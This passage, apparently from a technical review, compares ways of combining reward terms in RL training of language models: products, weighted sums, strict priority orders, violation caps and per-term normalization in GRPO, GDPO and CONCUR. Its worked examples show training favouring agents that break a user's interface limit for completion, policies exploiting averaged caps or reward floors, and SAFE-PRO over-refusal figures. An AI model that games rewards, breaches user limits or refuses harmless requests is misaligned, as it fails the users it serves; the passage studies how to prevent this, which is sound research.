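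Two features of the product help explain the collapse. A response whose segment misses the event earns zero whatever class it names, so the model learns about classes only when it has already found the right moment. And a wrong class doesn't earn zero, because the 0.3 guarantees 30% of the timing score. For a video with one event, always guessing the common class earns on average

$$0.62 \times 1 + 0.38 \times 0.3 \approx 0.73$$

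of what a perfect classifier would earn with the same timing. The sum removes the dependence on timing, but then the model can earn the classification reward without placing the segment well.

Multiplying scores suited the tool and smart-home tasks better than the video task, because partial success in the first two is worth little. Perfect inputs are useless if the tool doesn't exist, and a correct command still fails if it goes to the wrong room. In the video task, each part is useful alone. A reviewer can classify a clip that the model has located, or search a video that the model has correctly flagged.

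How often the model scores above zero on every factor when training begins also matters. If one factor is usually zero, the product is usually zero whatever the other scores are, as happened with the timing score in the video task. Liu first trained the assistant on 4,200 worked examples, after which 45% of its attempts had a positive correctness score. That share rose to 78% during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained its model on examples of safe and helpful answers before using the product as the reward.

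Yu improved the results while still multiplying the scores. The revised reward compares each predicted segment with a specific true one and softens the segment boundaries, so that near misses get some reward. It also gives rare classes more weight, and the training data repeats videos that contain them. The average timing score rose from 24.8% to 29.8%, and the model found all the events in the rarest class, though the test set has only 35 of them. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but the result shows that a product can work on this task.

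A graded score is useful only if the grader can assign it consistently. *SAIL-RL* compared yes-or-no verdicts from its judge model with continuous scores from 0 to 1, and the verdicts gave results 2.1, 4.4 and 3.3 points higher on three benchmarks. On two of them, switching to continuous scores lowered accuracy more than switching from the product to the sum. The paper attributes the weaker results of continuous scores to noise, since a judge can't reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8. It may therefore be better to have the judge answer several yes-or-no questions about the user's request and average the answers into $I$ before multiplying by $T$, provided that a serious breach still brings $I$ to zero.

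## The case for a strict priority order

If a user says "whatever you do, don't change the public interface", a strict priority order fits the instruction better than a product of the reward terms, because completion counts only between responses with equal intent scores.

*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) illustrates a strict priority order with Leibniz's ass, a donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, so a donkey that refuses to risk either plate never moves and starves. The paper's solution ranks eating above guarding the plates, but counts food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. All plans that keep the donkey alive then tie on eating, and among them the donkey chooses the one that loses the fewest plates.

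The cap on food matters as much as the order. Gábor and colleagues point out that a second goal is useful only if the first has several optimal solutions. If more food were always better, the donkey would guard a plate only when it could do so without losing any food. A developer who puts intent first has the same problem, because two agents rarely have exactly the same average intent score, so the second goal would rarely decide between them.

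A second goal can also help a model learn the first. In the same paper, a program learned to play tic-tac-toe with winning as its first goal and finishing quickly as its second. Depending on the opponent, it avoided losing in 85% to 100% of the game endings it could reach, compared with 73% to 76% for a program trained only to win. The second goal helped by making untried moves look attractive, which led the program to explore more. The program trained only to win did about as well once it had to try more moves.

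### When no single number is enough

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, so it treats a model as a gamble over responses. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern gives four conditions under which a person's preferences between gambles can be represented by assigning each outcome a number and comparing the gambles' probability-weighted averages. One condition, continuity, requires that if someone prefers gamble $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

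Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe a simple preference that violates continuity. Under their "Safety First" condition, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble that avoids it. If someone with this preference also prefers some safe outcomes to others, no single number per outcome can represent their preferences.

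To see why, suppose a working repair is worth 1, a failed repair that leaves the interface alone is worth 0, and any change to the interface is worth $-M$. An agent that changes the interface with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise repairs the bug is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon M$$

on average. This is above zero whenever $\varepsilon < 1/(1+M)$. With $M = 999$, an agent that changes the interface once in 2,000 attempts beats one that never changes it and never repairs anything. Safety First requires the second agent to win however small $\varepsilon$ is, so no finite $M$ is large enough.

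If the other three conditions hold, and continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough to rank gambles. The person first compares the probability of a safe outcome and, if the probabilities are equal, compares the average value of the safe outcomes. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a weighted sum can reproduce an intent-first order on binary scores, because that result applies to single responses, not gambles.

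Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a strict order keeps a convenient property of ordinary reinforcement learning. In any finite decision problem where later rewards count for less than earlier ones, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never randomizes and is best from every starting point. If the developer instead maximizes one goal subject to a limit on another, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on the starting point.

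For example, suppose a cautious way of repairing bugs never changes the interface and repairs the bug 40% of the time, while a bold way changes the interface 20% of the time and repairs the bug 90% of the time. The best policy always uses the cautious way under an intent-first order and always uses the bold way under the sum $2I + T$, where the bold way averages 2.5 and the cautious way 2.4. If the developer instead allows interface changes in at most 5% of attempts, the best policy uses the bold way on a random quarter of attempts and repairs 52.5% of the bugs.

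The theorem guarantees that a best policy exists, but training may not find it. According to the paper, strict priority orders suit only goals that people can't trade off, and such goals may be uncommon in practice.

### Ordering responses and ordering policies

A language model's policy is how likely it is to give each response to each prompt. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define a strict order on policies. They take the policies with the highest average on the first reward, then keep those among them with the highest average on the second, and so on.

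This can give a different result from ordering single responses. Suppose both scores are pass-or-fail, and two policies have these averages:

| Policy | Average $I$ | Average $T$ | $2I + T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Q | 0.89 | 0.95 | 2.73 |

The strict order on averages picks P, because 0.90 is higher than 0.89. The sum picks Q, even though it ranks responses A, B, C and D in the intent-first order. For the sum to pick P, the developer would have to weight intent more than 85 times as heavily as completion.

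Over 1,000 tasks, P breaks the user's limit 100 times and completes 100 tasks, while Q breaks it 110 times and completes 950. Choosing P avoids ten breaches but completes 850 fewer tasks. P is the better choice if a breach is more than 85 times as bad as an unfinished task, as it might be if the agent could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

But a user with that much at stake probably shouldn't run P either. An agent that edits nothing has an average $I$ of 1, so the strict order ranks it above both P and Q. Anyone who runs an imperfect coding agent has accepted some chance of a breach in return for finished work, and a strict order on averages doesn't allow that trade.

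A user can still prefer C to B. The user may prefer a failed repair to one that changes the interface, and also accept a one-point higher chance of a changed interface in return for a much higher chance of a good repair. These preferences are consistent, and they favor ranking responses by intent first while allowing trade-offs between policies. Maximizing the average of $2I + T$ does both, although the developer still has to decide whether 2 is the right weight.

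A strict order on averages is also very sensitive to sampling error. If a developer tests P and Q on 1,000 separate tasks each, the standard error of the difference in $I$ is about 0.014, which is larger than the difference. The developer would need about 7,500 tasks per policy for the difference to equal two standard errors. With fewer tasks, chance could easily determine which policy ranks higher, and the large difference in completion would not affect the ranking.

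### Thresholds, tolerances and caps

Developers can use a threshold, like the cap on the donkey's food, to keep the priority on intent without letting tiny differences in intent decide every comparison. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) clips every objective except the last at a level the user sets, above which the user is indifferent to further gains. If the developer clips average intent at 0.85, P and Q tie on intent and Q wins on completion, but if the developer clips it at 0.90, P wins.

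A second way is to allow a tolerance. Skalse and colleagues keep every policy whose average on the first reward is within a set distance of the best attainable average, then compare those policies on the second reward. An agent that edits nothing averages 1 on intent, so a tolerance of 0.02 would exclude both P and Q, and the developer would need 0.11 to admit Q.

Measuring the distance from the best policy is still better than comparing policies in pairs, which can go in circles. Suppose differences in intent of up to 0.02 don't count, and three policies score as follows:

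| Policy | Average $I$ | Average $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.885 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.870 | 0.9 |

The second policy beats the first on completion, and the third beats the second on completion, but the first beats the third on intent.

Tolerances on single actions can add up too. One of the paper's algorithms estimates each action's value on each reward, keeps the actions within $\tau$ of the best on the first reward, and chooses among them by the second. The loss on the first reward can reach $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.001 per action can lead to a total loss of up to 0.1. The algorithm reaches the exact strict optimum if $\tau$ is smaller than every gap between two actions' values, but a developer generally can't know those gaps in advance.

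A third way is constrained training, which caps how often the model breaks a limit. Let $V$ be 1 if a response breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and let $\delta$ be the highest acceptable violation rate. The goal is to maximize the average of $T$ while keeping the average of $V$ at or below $\delta$. A common method trains on

$$R = T - \lambda V$$

and adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(v - \delta)\bigr)$$

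where $v$ is the current violation rate and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the model breaks the limit too often and falls once the rate is below the cap. At any moment the reward is still a weighted sum, but the developer chooses a violation rate instead of a weight.

A rate such as "at most 2% of responses" is much easier to explain to users than a weight of 85. A cap also gives no extra credit to an agent that meets it by editing nothing and so completes no tasks. With a cap of 12%, both P and Q qualify and Q wins. But the cap applies to an average, so the model can concentrate its violations on the tasks where breaking the limit helps most. Separate caps for different kinds of limit would reduce this problem.

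The developer also has to choose the cap before knowing what is achievable. If the cap is too strict, no policy can meet it, and if it is too loose, training does not push the model to do better. For Skalse and colleagues, the main advantage of a strict order is that it finds the safest achievable policy without a target. Their version for neural networks uses the same kind of adjustable penalty to keep the first reward within a small tolerance of the level it has already reached, while training improves the second.

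One experiment compared strict-order agents, which minimize a safety cost first and then maximize reward, with constrained training in three small simulated environments. In a grid with unsafe squares, the safest agent used a strict order but never earned any reward. Two other strict-order agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the three constrained agents.

The third environment was a busy road junction. Every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but the strict-order agents still learned to earn more reward. So an agent that couldn't learn to keep a firm limit would still learn to finish the task. The paper describes this as failing gracefully, but for a user who set the limit it is closer to the opposite. The methods also don't guarantee safety during training. All three environments are far simpler than language-model training, so these results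 are weak evidence about which approach would work better there.

### Testing two claims of strict priority

Some language-model rewards claim a strict priority that their formulas don't enforce. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small model to write research proposals, with what it calls lexicographic rewards. A judge model checks nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary (grounding in existing work, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and four are secondary (layout, writing, innovation and length). If a proposal meets $p$ primary and $s$ secondary criteria, the printed formula is

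$$R = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4 \\ p + s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Primary criteria met | Reward with no secondary criteria | Reward with all four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The highest reward, 7, goes to a proposal that fails two primary criteria. Fixing one of those failures lowers the reward to 4, and a perfect proposal gets only 5.

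According to the paper, secondary criteria give the model more to learn from early in training but would dilute the signal once a proposal meets nearly all the primary ones. But the formula removes the secondary points at $p = 4$ without replacing them. Adding 4 to the top line would remove the drop, giving rewards of 8 and 9. Even then, a proposal that meets two primary and four secondary criteria would outscore one that meets three primary criteria alone, 6 to 3. A reward of $5p + s$ would put the number of primary criteria strictly first, because $s$ is at most 4.

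If the training code follows the printed formula, the fault probably affected training. In the final evaluation, which used a different judge, the trained model's first drafts met an average of 1.45 primary criteria, so most would have earned the plain sum. Its revised drafts met an average of 3.17 primary criteria and about 2.6 secondary criteria. A revised draft that met three primary criteria would typically earn about 5.6, and meeting a fourth would cut that to 4.

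*EvoIdeator* argues that its model's strong scores on rigor and weaker ones on innovation and length confirm the priority order. However, the trained model's first drafts scored higher than the untrained model's on two secondary criteria, writing (0.96, up from 0.75) and innovation (0.32, up from 0.21), while two of the primary criteria, problem and risk, hardly changed. A plain sum of the reward terms could easily produce the same pattern.

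Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, rely on a large weight to put safety first. Their method, SAFE-PRO, trains models that read images and text to ask a question when a request could be dangerous. For example, a user might show bleach and an acidic cleaner and ask the model to follow the labels, without saying whether they plan to mix the two. The reward is

$$R = 1.0\,S + 0.2\,H - 0.3\,O + 0.05\,E$$

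where $S$ is 1 for a safe answer, $H$ is helpfulness from 0 to 1, and $O$ is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request. The efficiency term $E$ falls from 1.5 to 0 as the model asks up to three questions.

On single responses, these weights rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. An unsafe answer earns at most $0.2 + 0.075 = 0.275$, while a safe answer earns at least 0.70, even if it is an unhelpful refusal of a harmless request after three questions.

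The weights don't guarantee that a safer policy earns more reward. Suppose one policy is always safe, averages 0.3 on helpfulness and wrongly refuses 30% of the time, while another is safe 95% of the time, averages 0.8 on helpfulness and wrongly refuses 5% of the time. If both ask the same number of questions, the first earns 0.97 before the efficiency term and the second earns about 1.10, so training favors the less safe policy.

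In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the lower-priority terms didn't seem to make the model less safe. When they removed the penalty for over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 19.7% to 33.5%, and the share of harmful conversations that ended unsafely also rose, from 15.8% to 18.0%. They also report that when they gave safety and over-refusal similar weights in early experiments, the model alternated between refusing too much and complying unsafely. This supports a large safety weight, although such a weight doesn't guarantee safe behavior, since about 16% of harmful conversations still ended unsafely.

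### Choosing a teacher by priority

The method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, LMOPD, uses the priority order to choose a teacher for each response. It works as follows.

1. Developers train specialist models from the same starting point, each on one goal or a few related goals.
2. A student model writes eight responses to each prompt, and graders score every response on every goal.
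3. For each response, the method checks the goals in order and stops at the first one the response falls short on. For a pass-or-fail goal, that means failing it. For a graded goal, it means scoring below the group's average.
4. The student learns to imitate the specialist for that goal, token by token, on the response it wrote. A response that falls short on nothing gets essentially no correction.

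If intent came first, responses B and D would go to an intent specialist, C would go to a completion specialist, and A would need no correction. The paper's order starts with correct answers to mathematics problems, so the paper doesn't test putting intent first.

Choosing the right specialist isn't enough, because a specialist in short answers might discourage a step that the correctness specialist would encourage. At each token, the method represents a specialist's correction as a list of numbers, $d$, showing how much more or less likely that specialist makes each possible token than the student does. It compares $d$ with the correction $c$ from each higher-priority specialist. If their inner product $\langle d, c\rangle$ is negative, the two corrections conflict, and the method removes the conflicting part:

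$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{\langle d, c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

In a simplified case with $d = (2, -1)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, the inner product is $-1$ and the result is $(2, 0)$. The part of the lower-priority correction that doesn't conflict is unchanged.

The paper measures the share of the best specialist's improvement over the starting model that the student retains. A score of 100% means the student matches the specialist, and a negative score means it is worse than the starting model. The table shows the results with four specialists and five goals, listed from highest to lowest priority.

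| Training | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
| Without removing conflicts | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Random specialist, conflicts not removed | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Reward gated on correctness | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Weighted sum, 25 to 1 for correctness | −25.7% | 5.6% | −35.6% | 36.0% | 46.3% |

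Choosing specialists in priority order made the largest difference. With randomly chosen specialists, the student became less accurate than the starting model. Removing conflicts then further improved results on the top two goals, with losses mostly in efficiency and conciseness.

These percentages make the differences in accuracy look larger than they are. The best specialist raised accuracy only from 71.1% to 75.2%. LMOPD reached 74.8%, the gated reward 73.4%, and LMOPD without conflict removal about 73.3%. Each four-specialist result comes from one training run, and the standard errors on retained accuracy are around 10 to 15 percentage points. The advantage over random specialists is clear, but the benefit of removing conflicts is less certain.

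In a simpler experiment with two specialists and three goals, LMOPD retained 102.9% of the accuracy gain, compared with 95.3% without conflict removal and 30.4% with random specialists. Conflict removal could apply to only 0.6% of the responses, so it probably didn't cause the difference between the first two figures. Results also varied from 89% to 120% across three training runs of the full method.

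NVIDIA's comparison left open whether a very small weight on the easy goals could work as well as a condition, and the weighted sums help answer this. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 55.9%. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each other goal raised accuracy to 70.0%, still below both the starting model and the gated reward, although the answers were shorter than with the gate.

LMOPD has drawbacks too. A low-priority specialist teaches only when a response passes every higher goal, so it may rarely teach at all. The student also ended up slightly worse than the starting model at verification and efficiency. The paper calls the method a local heuristic because it corrects single responses and doesn't guarantee a strict order on the student's averages. Removing one conflict can also bring back one removed earlier. A developer who wanted to put intent first would also need a good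 intent specialist and a checker reliable enough to decide when that specialist should teach.

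## Whether the priority survives normalization

GRPO trains a model on advantages, not on raw rewards. Adding the weighted terms and then dividing the total by its standard deviation preserves the ranking of responses within the group. Dividing each term by its own standard deviation before adding can reverse that ranking, so a response that violates intent can get a higher advantage than one that respects it, even when the reward formula puts intent first.

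### What GRPO loses and GDPO restores

Liu and colleagues proposed dividing each term separately because GRPO erases some differences between groups. In their example, the model writes two responses to each prompt and a grader scores them on two pass-or-fail terms, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now passes both terms instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. For groups of equal size, this choice rescales every advantage by the same factor.)

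Their alternative, GDPO, has three steps.

1. Standardize each term within the group, by subtracting the term's group average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply the standardized scores by the developer's weights and add them.
3. Standardize the results again over the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of terms.

Before the batch step, the pair with totals of 0 and 2 gets values of −1.41 and 1.41, twice the magnitude of those for a pair that differs on only one term.

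GRPO loses information about how groups compare, but within a group its advantages keep the order of the totals and the relative size of the gaps. GDPO doesn't restore every difference. When three responses each have a total of 1, and two pass only the first term while one passes only the second, GDPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Each response that passes one term fails the other, so the standardized scores cancel. Liu and colleagues say the advantages in this case would be nonzero. For the same reason, if intent and completion have equal weights, the model learns nothing under either method from a group made up only of B and C responses.

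The GDPO paper tests its method by training small models to call software tools. The format term was 0 or 1, and the correctness term ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five runs on a tool-calling benchmark.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None of this training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
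| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None of this training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though only slightly better on format with the larger model. One likely reason is that correctness has six times the range of format and so dominates a plain sum. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, give this explanation for GRPO's slow progress on format in the same task. A developer could also correct the imbalance by dividing the correctness score by six before adding, so these results support balancing the terms more than they support GDPO's method of balancing them.

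Later comparisons are mixed. In a similar tool-calling experiment, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reported that GDPO scored higher than GRPO with a 1.5B model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower with a 3B model (35.6% against 36.3%). Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions with up to 17 reward terms per question. Their 14B model's best score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, averaged 0.207 with GDPO and 0.232 with a weighted sum.

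### A reversal

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard bug. Four leave the public interface alone but fail to fix the bug, like response C. One fixes it by changing the interface, like B. The other three change the interface and still fail to fix the bug, like D. The developer puts intent first with the reward $1.2I + T$, which scores C at 1.2 and B at 1.0.

Half the attempts respect intent, so $I$ has a sample standard deviation of 0.53, and its standardized scores are 0.94 for a pass and −0.94 for a fail. Only one attempt in eight completes the task, so $T$ has a standard deviation of 0.35, and its standardized scores are 2.47 for the success and −0.35 for each failure. With a weight of 1.2 on intent, B gets $-1.12 + 2.47 = 1.35$ and C gets $1.12 - 0.35 = 0.77$.

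| Response | Attempts | $1.2I + T$ | Add, then standardize | Standardize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: respects intent, fails the task | 4 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| B: completes the task, violates intent | 1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.35 |
| D: fails on both | 3 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.48 |

Adding the reward terms and then standardizing the sum keeps C ahead of B, but standardizing each term before adding puts B well ahead, because task success is rarer in this group than respect for intent. The one B attempt then gets about 1.8 times as much encouragement as each C attempt, though the four C attempts together still get more.

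Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove the general rule while training a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle. Adding the terms before standardizing keeps the developer's weights. Standardizing each term first replaces its weight $w$ with $w/s$, where $s$ is the term's standard deviation in that group. Here, the ratio of intent's weight to completion's falls from 1.2 to about 0.79. The weights keep their intended ratios only if all the terms with nonzero weight have the same standard deviation. These standard deviations also change as the model learns, so the developer can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

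On pass-or-fail scores, standardizing first ranks C above B only if

$$\frac{w_I}{s_I} > \frac{w_T}{s_T}$$

The example is the worst case, where half the responses respect intent and only one succeeds at the task. For an even group size $G$, intent then needs more than $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$ times the weight of completion, which is about 1.5 times for groups of 8 and 4 times for groups of 64. With $2I + T$, the intent-first order therefore holds in groups of 8 but can fail in groups of 64, the size used in the original GRPO experiments.

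The weights also have to be applied after standardization. If the developer multiplies $I$ by 1.2 before standardizing it, its standard deviation grows by the same factor and the weight cancels. B then gets 1.54 and C gets 0.58. Montero and colleagues compared applying the weights before and after standardization for GDPO on a 7B model. The final HealthBench score was 0.026 when they were applied before and 0.213 when they were applied after, though each figure comes from a single run.

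Their own method, RVPO, replaces the sum of standardized scores with a soft minimum, which gives the most weight to the terms on which a response does worst. In the group of eight, a strict minimum would rank C above B, with scores of −0.35 and −0.94. But if only one attempt respected intent and four others completed the task, B would get the −0.35 and rank above C. The minimum favors whichever goal more of the group achieves, so it doesn't enforce the developer's priority. RVPO still raised the 14B model's best HealthBench score from GDPO's 0.207 to 0.254.

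Standardizing each term can also magnify noise. In an example from He and colleagues with four responses, one term is almost settled and varies by only 0.05 either way. Standardizing turns those variations into scores of 1.41 and −1.41, close in size to the 1.73 that a response gets for real progress on the other term. If the response that made progress is 0.05 low on the settled term, it totals about 0.32, less than the roughly 0.84 for a response that made no progress but is 0.05 high.

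### When adding first goes wrong

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue for standardizing the terms before adding them. Their training method gives each constraint a cap and an adjustable penalty. If the algorithm adds the terms first, changing one penalty also changes the standard deviation that divides all of them, which made the penalties harder to control. Standardizing first made training more stable in their experiments, although they acknowledge that it doesn't preserve the original objective exactly.

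That loss matters less with a cap than with fixed weights, because the penalty keeps rising while the model exceeds the cap, whatever the penalty's effective weight. If a fixed weight is meant to put intent first, nothing corrects it once it is distorted, so adding the terms before normalizing them is safer.

Adding the reward terms before normalizing preserves the ranking in each group, but it doesn't keep a small term small. Li, Woo and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems that dividing by the standard deviation cancels a small weight when every response in a group fails at the main goal. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same effect in agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents received a reward of 10 for completing a task, plus a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next.

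The weight on the prediction reward was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. In all three runs, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing at most 1% of tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of agents trained without the prediction reward. But this doesn't always work, since removing the division left Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model with no correctly formatted responses.

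A small term can also dominate when every response succeeds, but this isn't always harmful. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a 1.7B model on 30 competition problems without using the reference answers. They rewarded agreement with the most common answer and added a bonus of at most 0.05, based on how confident the model was or how its uncertainty varied along the response. The bonus is too small to put a disagreeing response ahead of an agreeing one, but when all the responses agree, it alone determines the advantages, and normalization almost cancels its weight. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was about two percentage points higher than with the agreement reward alone.

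### What a gate leaves open

A gate can protect the priority even if the algorithm standardizes each term separately. Suppose a developer treats $I(1+T)$ as two terms, $I$ and $I \cdot T$. B scores 0 on both, while C scores 1 on $I$ and 0 on $I \cdot T$, so C ranks above B for any positive weights and standard deviations. In the group of eight, $I \cdot T$ is zero for every attempt, so it has no effect. With a weight of 1.2 on $I$, each C attempt gets 1.12 and the B attempt gets −1.12.

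This protection depends on the gating term being pass-or-fail. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) study gates on graded terms. They train one model on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task has a primary term for success, such as the share of tests passed, and an extra reward for keeping responses short. Writing has a second extra term, a score from a reward model.

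A response passes the gate if its primary score is at least 0.5, and it then keeps its full score on the extra terms. On a failing response, no extra term can exceed the primary score. Because the gate doesn't restrict passing responses, one with a lower primary score can still score higher overall than another by doing better on an extra term. If every response has the maximum primary score, the extra terms alone determine which ones the model learns from.

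Leng and colleagues illustrate the second problem with groups of eight answers, a pass-or-fail primary term and one extra term of equal weight. In one group, all eight answers are correct, but one scores 0.01 lower than the others on the extra term, and GDPO gives it an advantage of −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct with full marks on the extra term and four are wrong. Each wrong answer gets −1.87, so GDPO penalizes the 0.01 shortfall more than a wrong answer.

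The comparison is a little unfair because an outlier always gets an extreme standardized score. A single wrong answer among seven correct ones would get −4.95, twice the penalty for the 0.01 shortfall. Even so, the size of the shortfall has no effect, since a difference of 0.5 would get the same penalty. Adding the terms before standardizing doesn't help either, because the correct answer would still get −2.47, while each wrong answer in the evenly split group would get only −0.94.

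### How CONCUR restores the order

CONCUR starts with GDPO's standardized scores and adjusts those of the gated extra terms to satisfy two constraints while minimizing the sum of squared changes.

- **Order:** a response with a higher primary score can't have a lower score on the extra term.
- **Ceiling:** responses with the maximum primary score must have equal scores on the extra term.

The algorithm first replaces the extra scores of all responses at the ceiling with their average. It then goes through the responses from the lowest primary score to the highest, and wherever the extra scores are out of order, it averages neighboring scores until the order is right. Finally, it adds the terms using the developer's weights and standardizes the totals over the batch, as GDPO does.

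In this example, four responses pass the gate, and both terms have a weight of 1:

| Primary score | Extra score | Extra, standardized | Extra after CONCUR | GDPO total | CONCUR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.67 | −1.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.26 | −0.32 | −1.53 | −0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.10 |

GDPO ranks the response with a primary score of 0.6 above the one with 0.8. CONCUR averages their extra scores, so the response with 0.8 ranks higher. It also averages the extra scores of the two responses at the ceiling, so those two tie. CONCUR never reverses the primary order within a group if the primary term gates every other term and all the weights are positive, but a term outside the gate can reverse it.

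Of the two versions, CONCUR-T always applies both constraints. CONCUR-A lifts the ceiling constraint for an extra term if, among passing responses, that term has agreed with the primary order more often than it has reversed that order. If the primary term is pass-or-fail, all passing responses have the same primary score and there is no order to compare against, so CONCUR-A keeps the ceiling constraint.

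### Results on 15 benchmarks

Leng and colleagues trained three models for 300 steps each and tested them on six benchmarks for mathematics and three each for programming, instruction following and writing. One comparison run used GDPO with the gated extra terms removed. The table shows averages over all 15 benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, extra terms removed | CONCUR-T | CONCUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
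| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 58.4 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

CONCUR beat GDPO by 4.4 to 5.7 points and beat training without the extra terms by 1.3 to 3.5 points. GRPO and GDPO were within 1.4 points of each other, so in this mixture, whether the algorithm added the reward terms before or after standardizing them mattered much less than what the extra terms could reward.

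Removing the extra terms raised mathematics scores by 8 to 9 points but lowered writing scores by 5 to 9. CONCUR-T kept most of the gain in mathematics and raised writing scores above GDPO's. The OLMo model is a partial exception, because it scored higher in mathematics and programming with the extra terms removed than with either version of CONCUR.

Each constraint helped where its problem was most common. The order constraint alone raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO, and adding the ceiling constraint raised mathematics scores by at least another 6.6 points. Halving the weights of the gated terms under GDPO was less effective, leaving all three averages more than three points below CONCUR's, though the team tried no other weight between zero and one.

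In mathematics, the ceiling constraint removes any reward for writing a shorter correct answer. This is close to dropping the length term, and the trained models' correct answers did score lower on length. However, Li, Lou and colleagues' multiplicative method, GR3, rewarded brevity among correct answers without reducing their 7B model's accuracy in mathematics, perhaps because they tuned the penalty carefully.

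The writing results depend partly on the judge. The model that scored the writing benchmarks had also served as the judge in training. Under that judge, CONCUR-T's gains over GDPO in writing were 6.3, 7.4 and 2.9 points on the three models; under a judge from another model family, they were 2.2, 5.6 and 0.9. Leng and colleagues note that they tested only one mixture of tasks, and that four of its five gated terms were length rewards. They measured performance on those terms during training but not on the benchmarks.

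### Putting intent first with CONCUR

None of these experiments used intent as the primary term, and the default version would work badly if they had. If $I$ is pass-or-fail and gates $T$, the gated terms are $I$ and $I \cdot T$, and every response that respects intent is at the ceiling. The ceiling constraint would give all these responses the same completion score, so response A, which fixes the bug, would get no more reward than C, which doesn't. CONCUR-A would have the same problem, because it can't lift the constraint when the primary term is pass-or-fail.

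A developer who wants intent to take priority over completion should therefore use the order constraint alone. The constraint changes nothing when intent is scored pass or fail, because the gate already preserves the order. When intent is graded, it prevents a gain in completion from reversing the intent order within a group.

That is useful only if small differences in intent should outrank completion. Leng and colleagues warn that the order constraint is wrong when a developer would accept a slightly lower primary score for a large gain elsewhere. As in a lexicographic order, a tiny difference in a judge's intent scores can be decisive, even if it is only noise. Rounding the scores into a few levels before applying the constraint would reduce the problem but would introduce a jump at each boundary. The constraint also governs only how the model learns from one group at a time, so it doesn't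 guarantee that average intent adherence rises after an update.

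## How much learning signal strict schemes leave

Gates and products give zero reward to every response that fails on either term, so there are more groups in which every response gets the same reward and GRPO has no learning signal.

### The chance of a silent group

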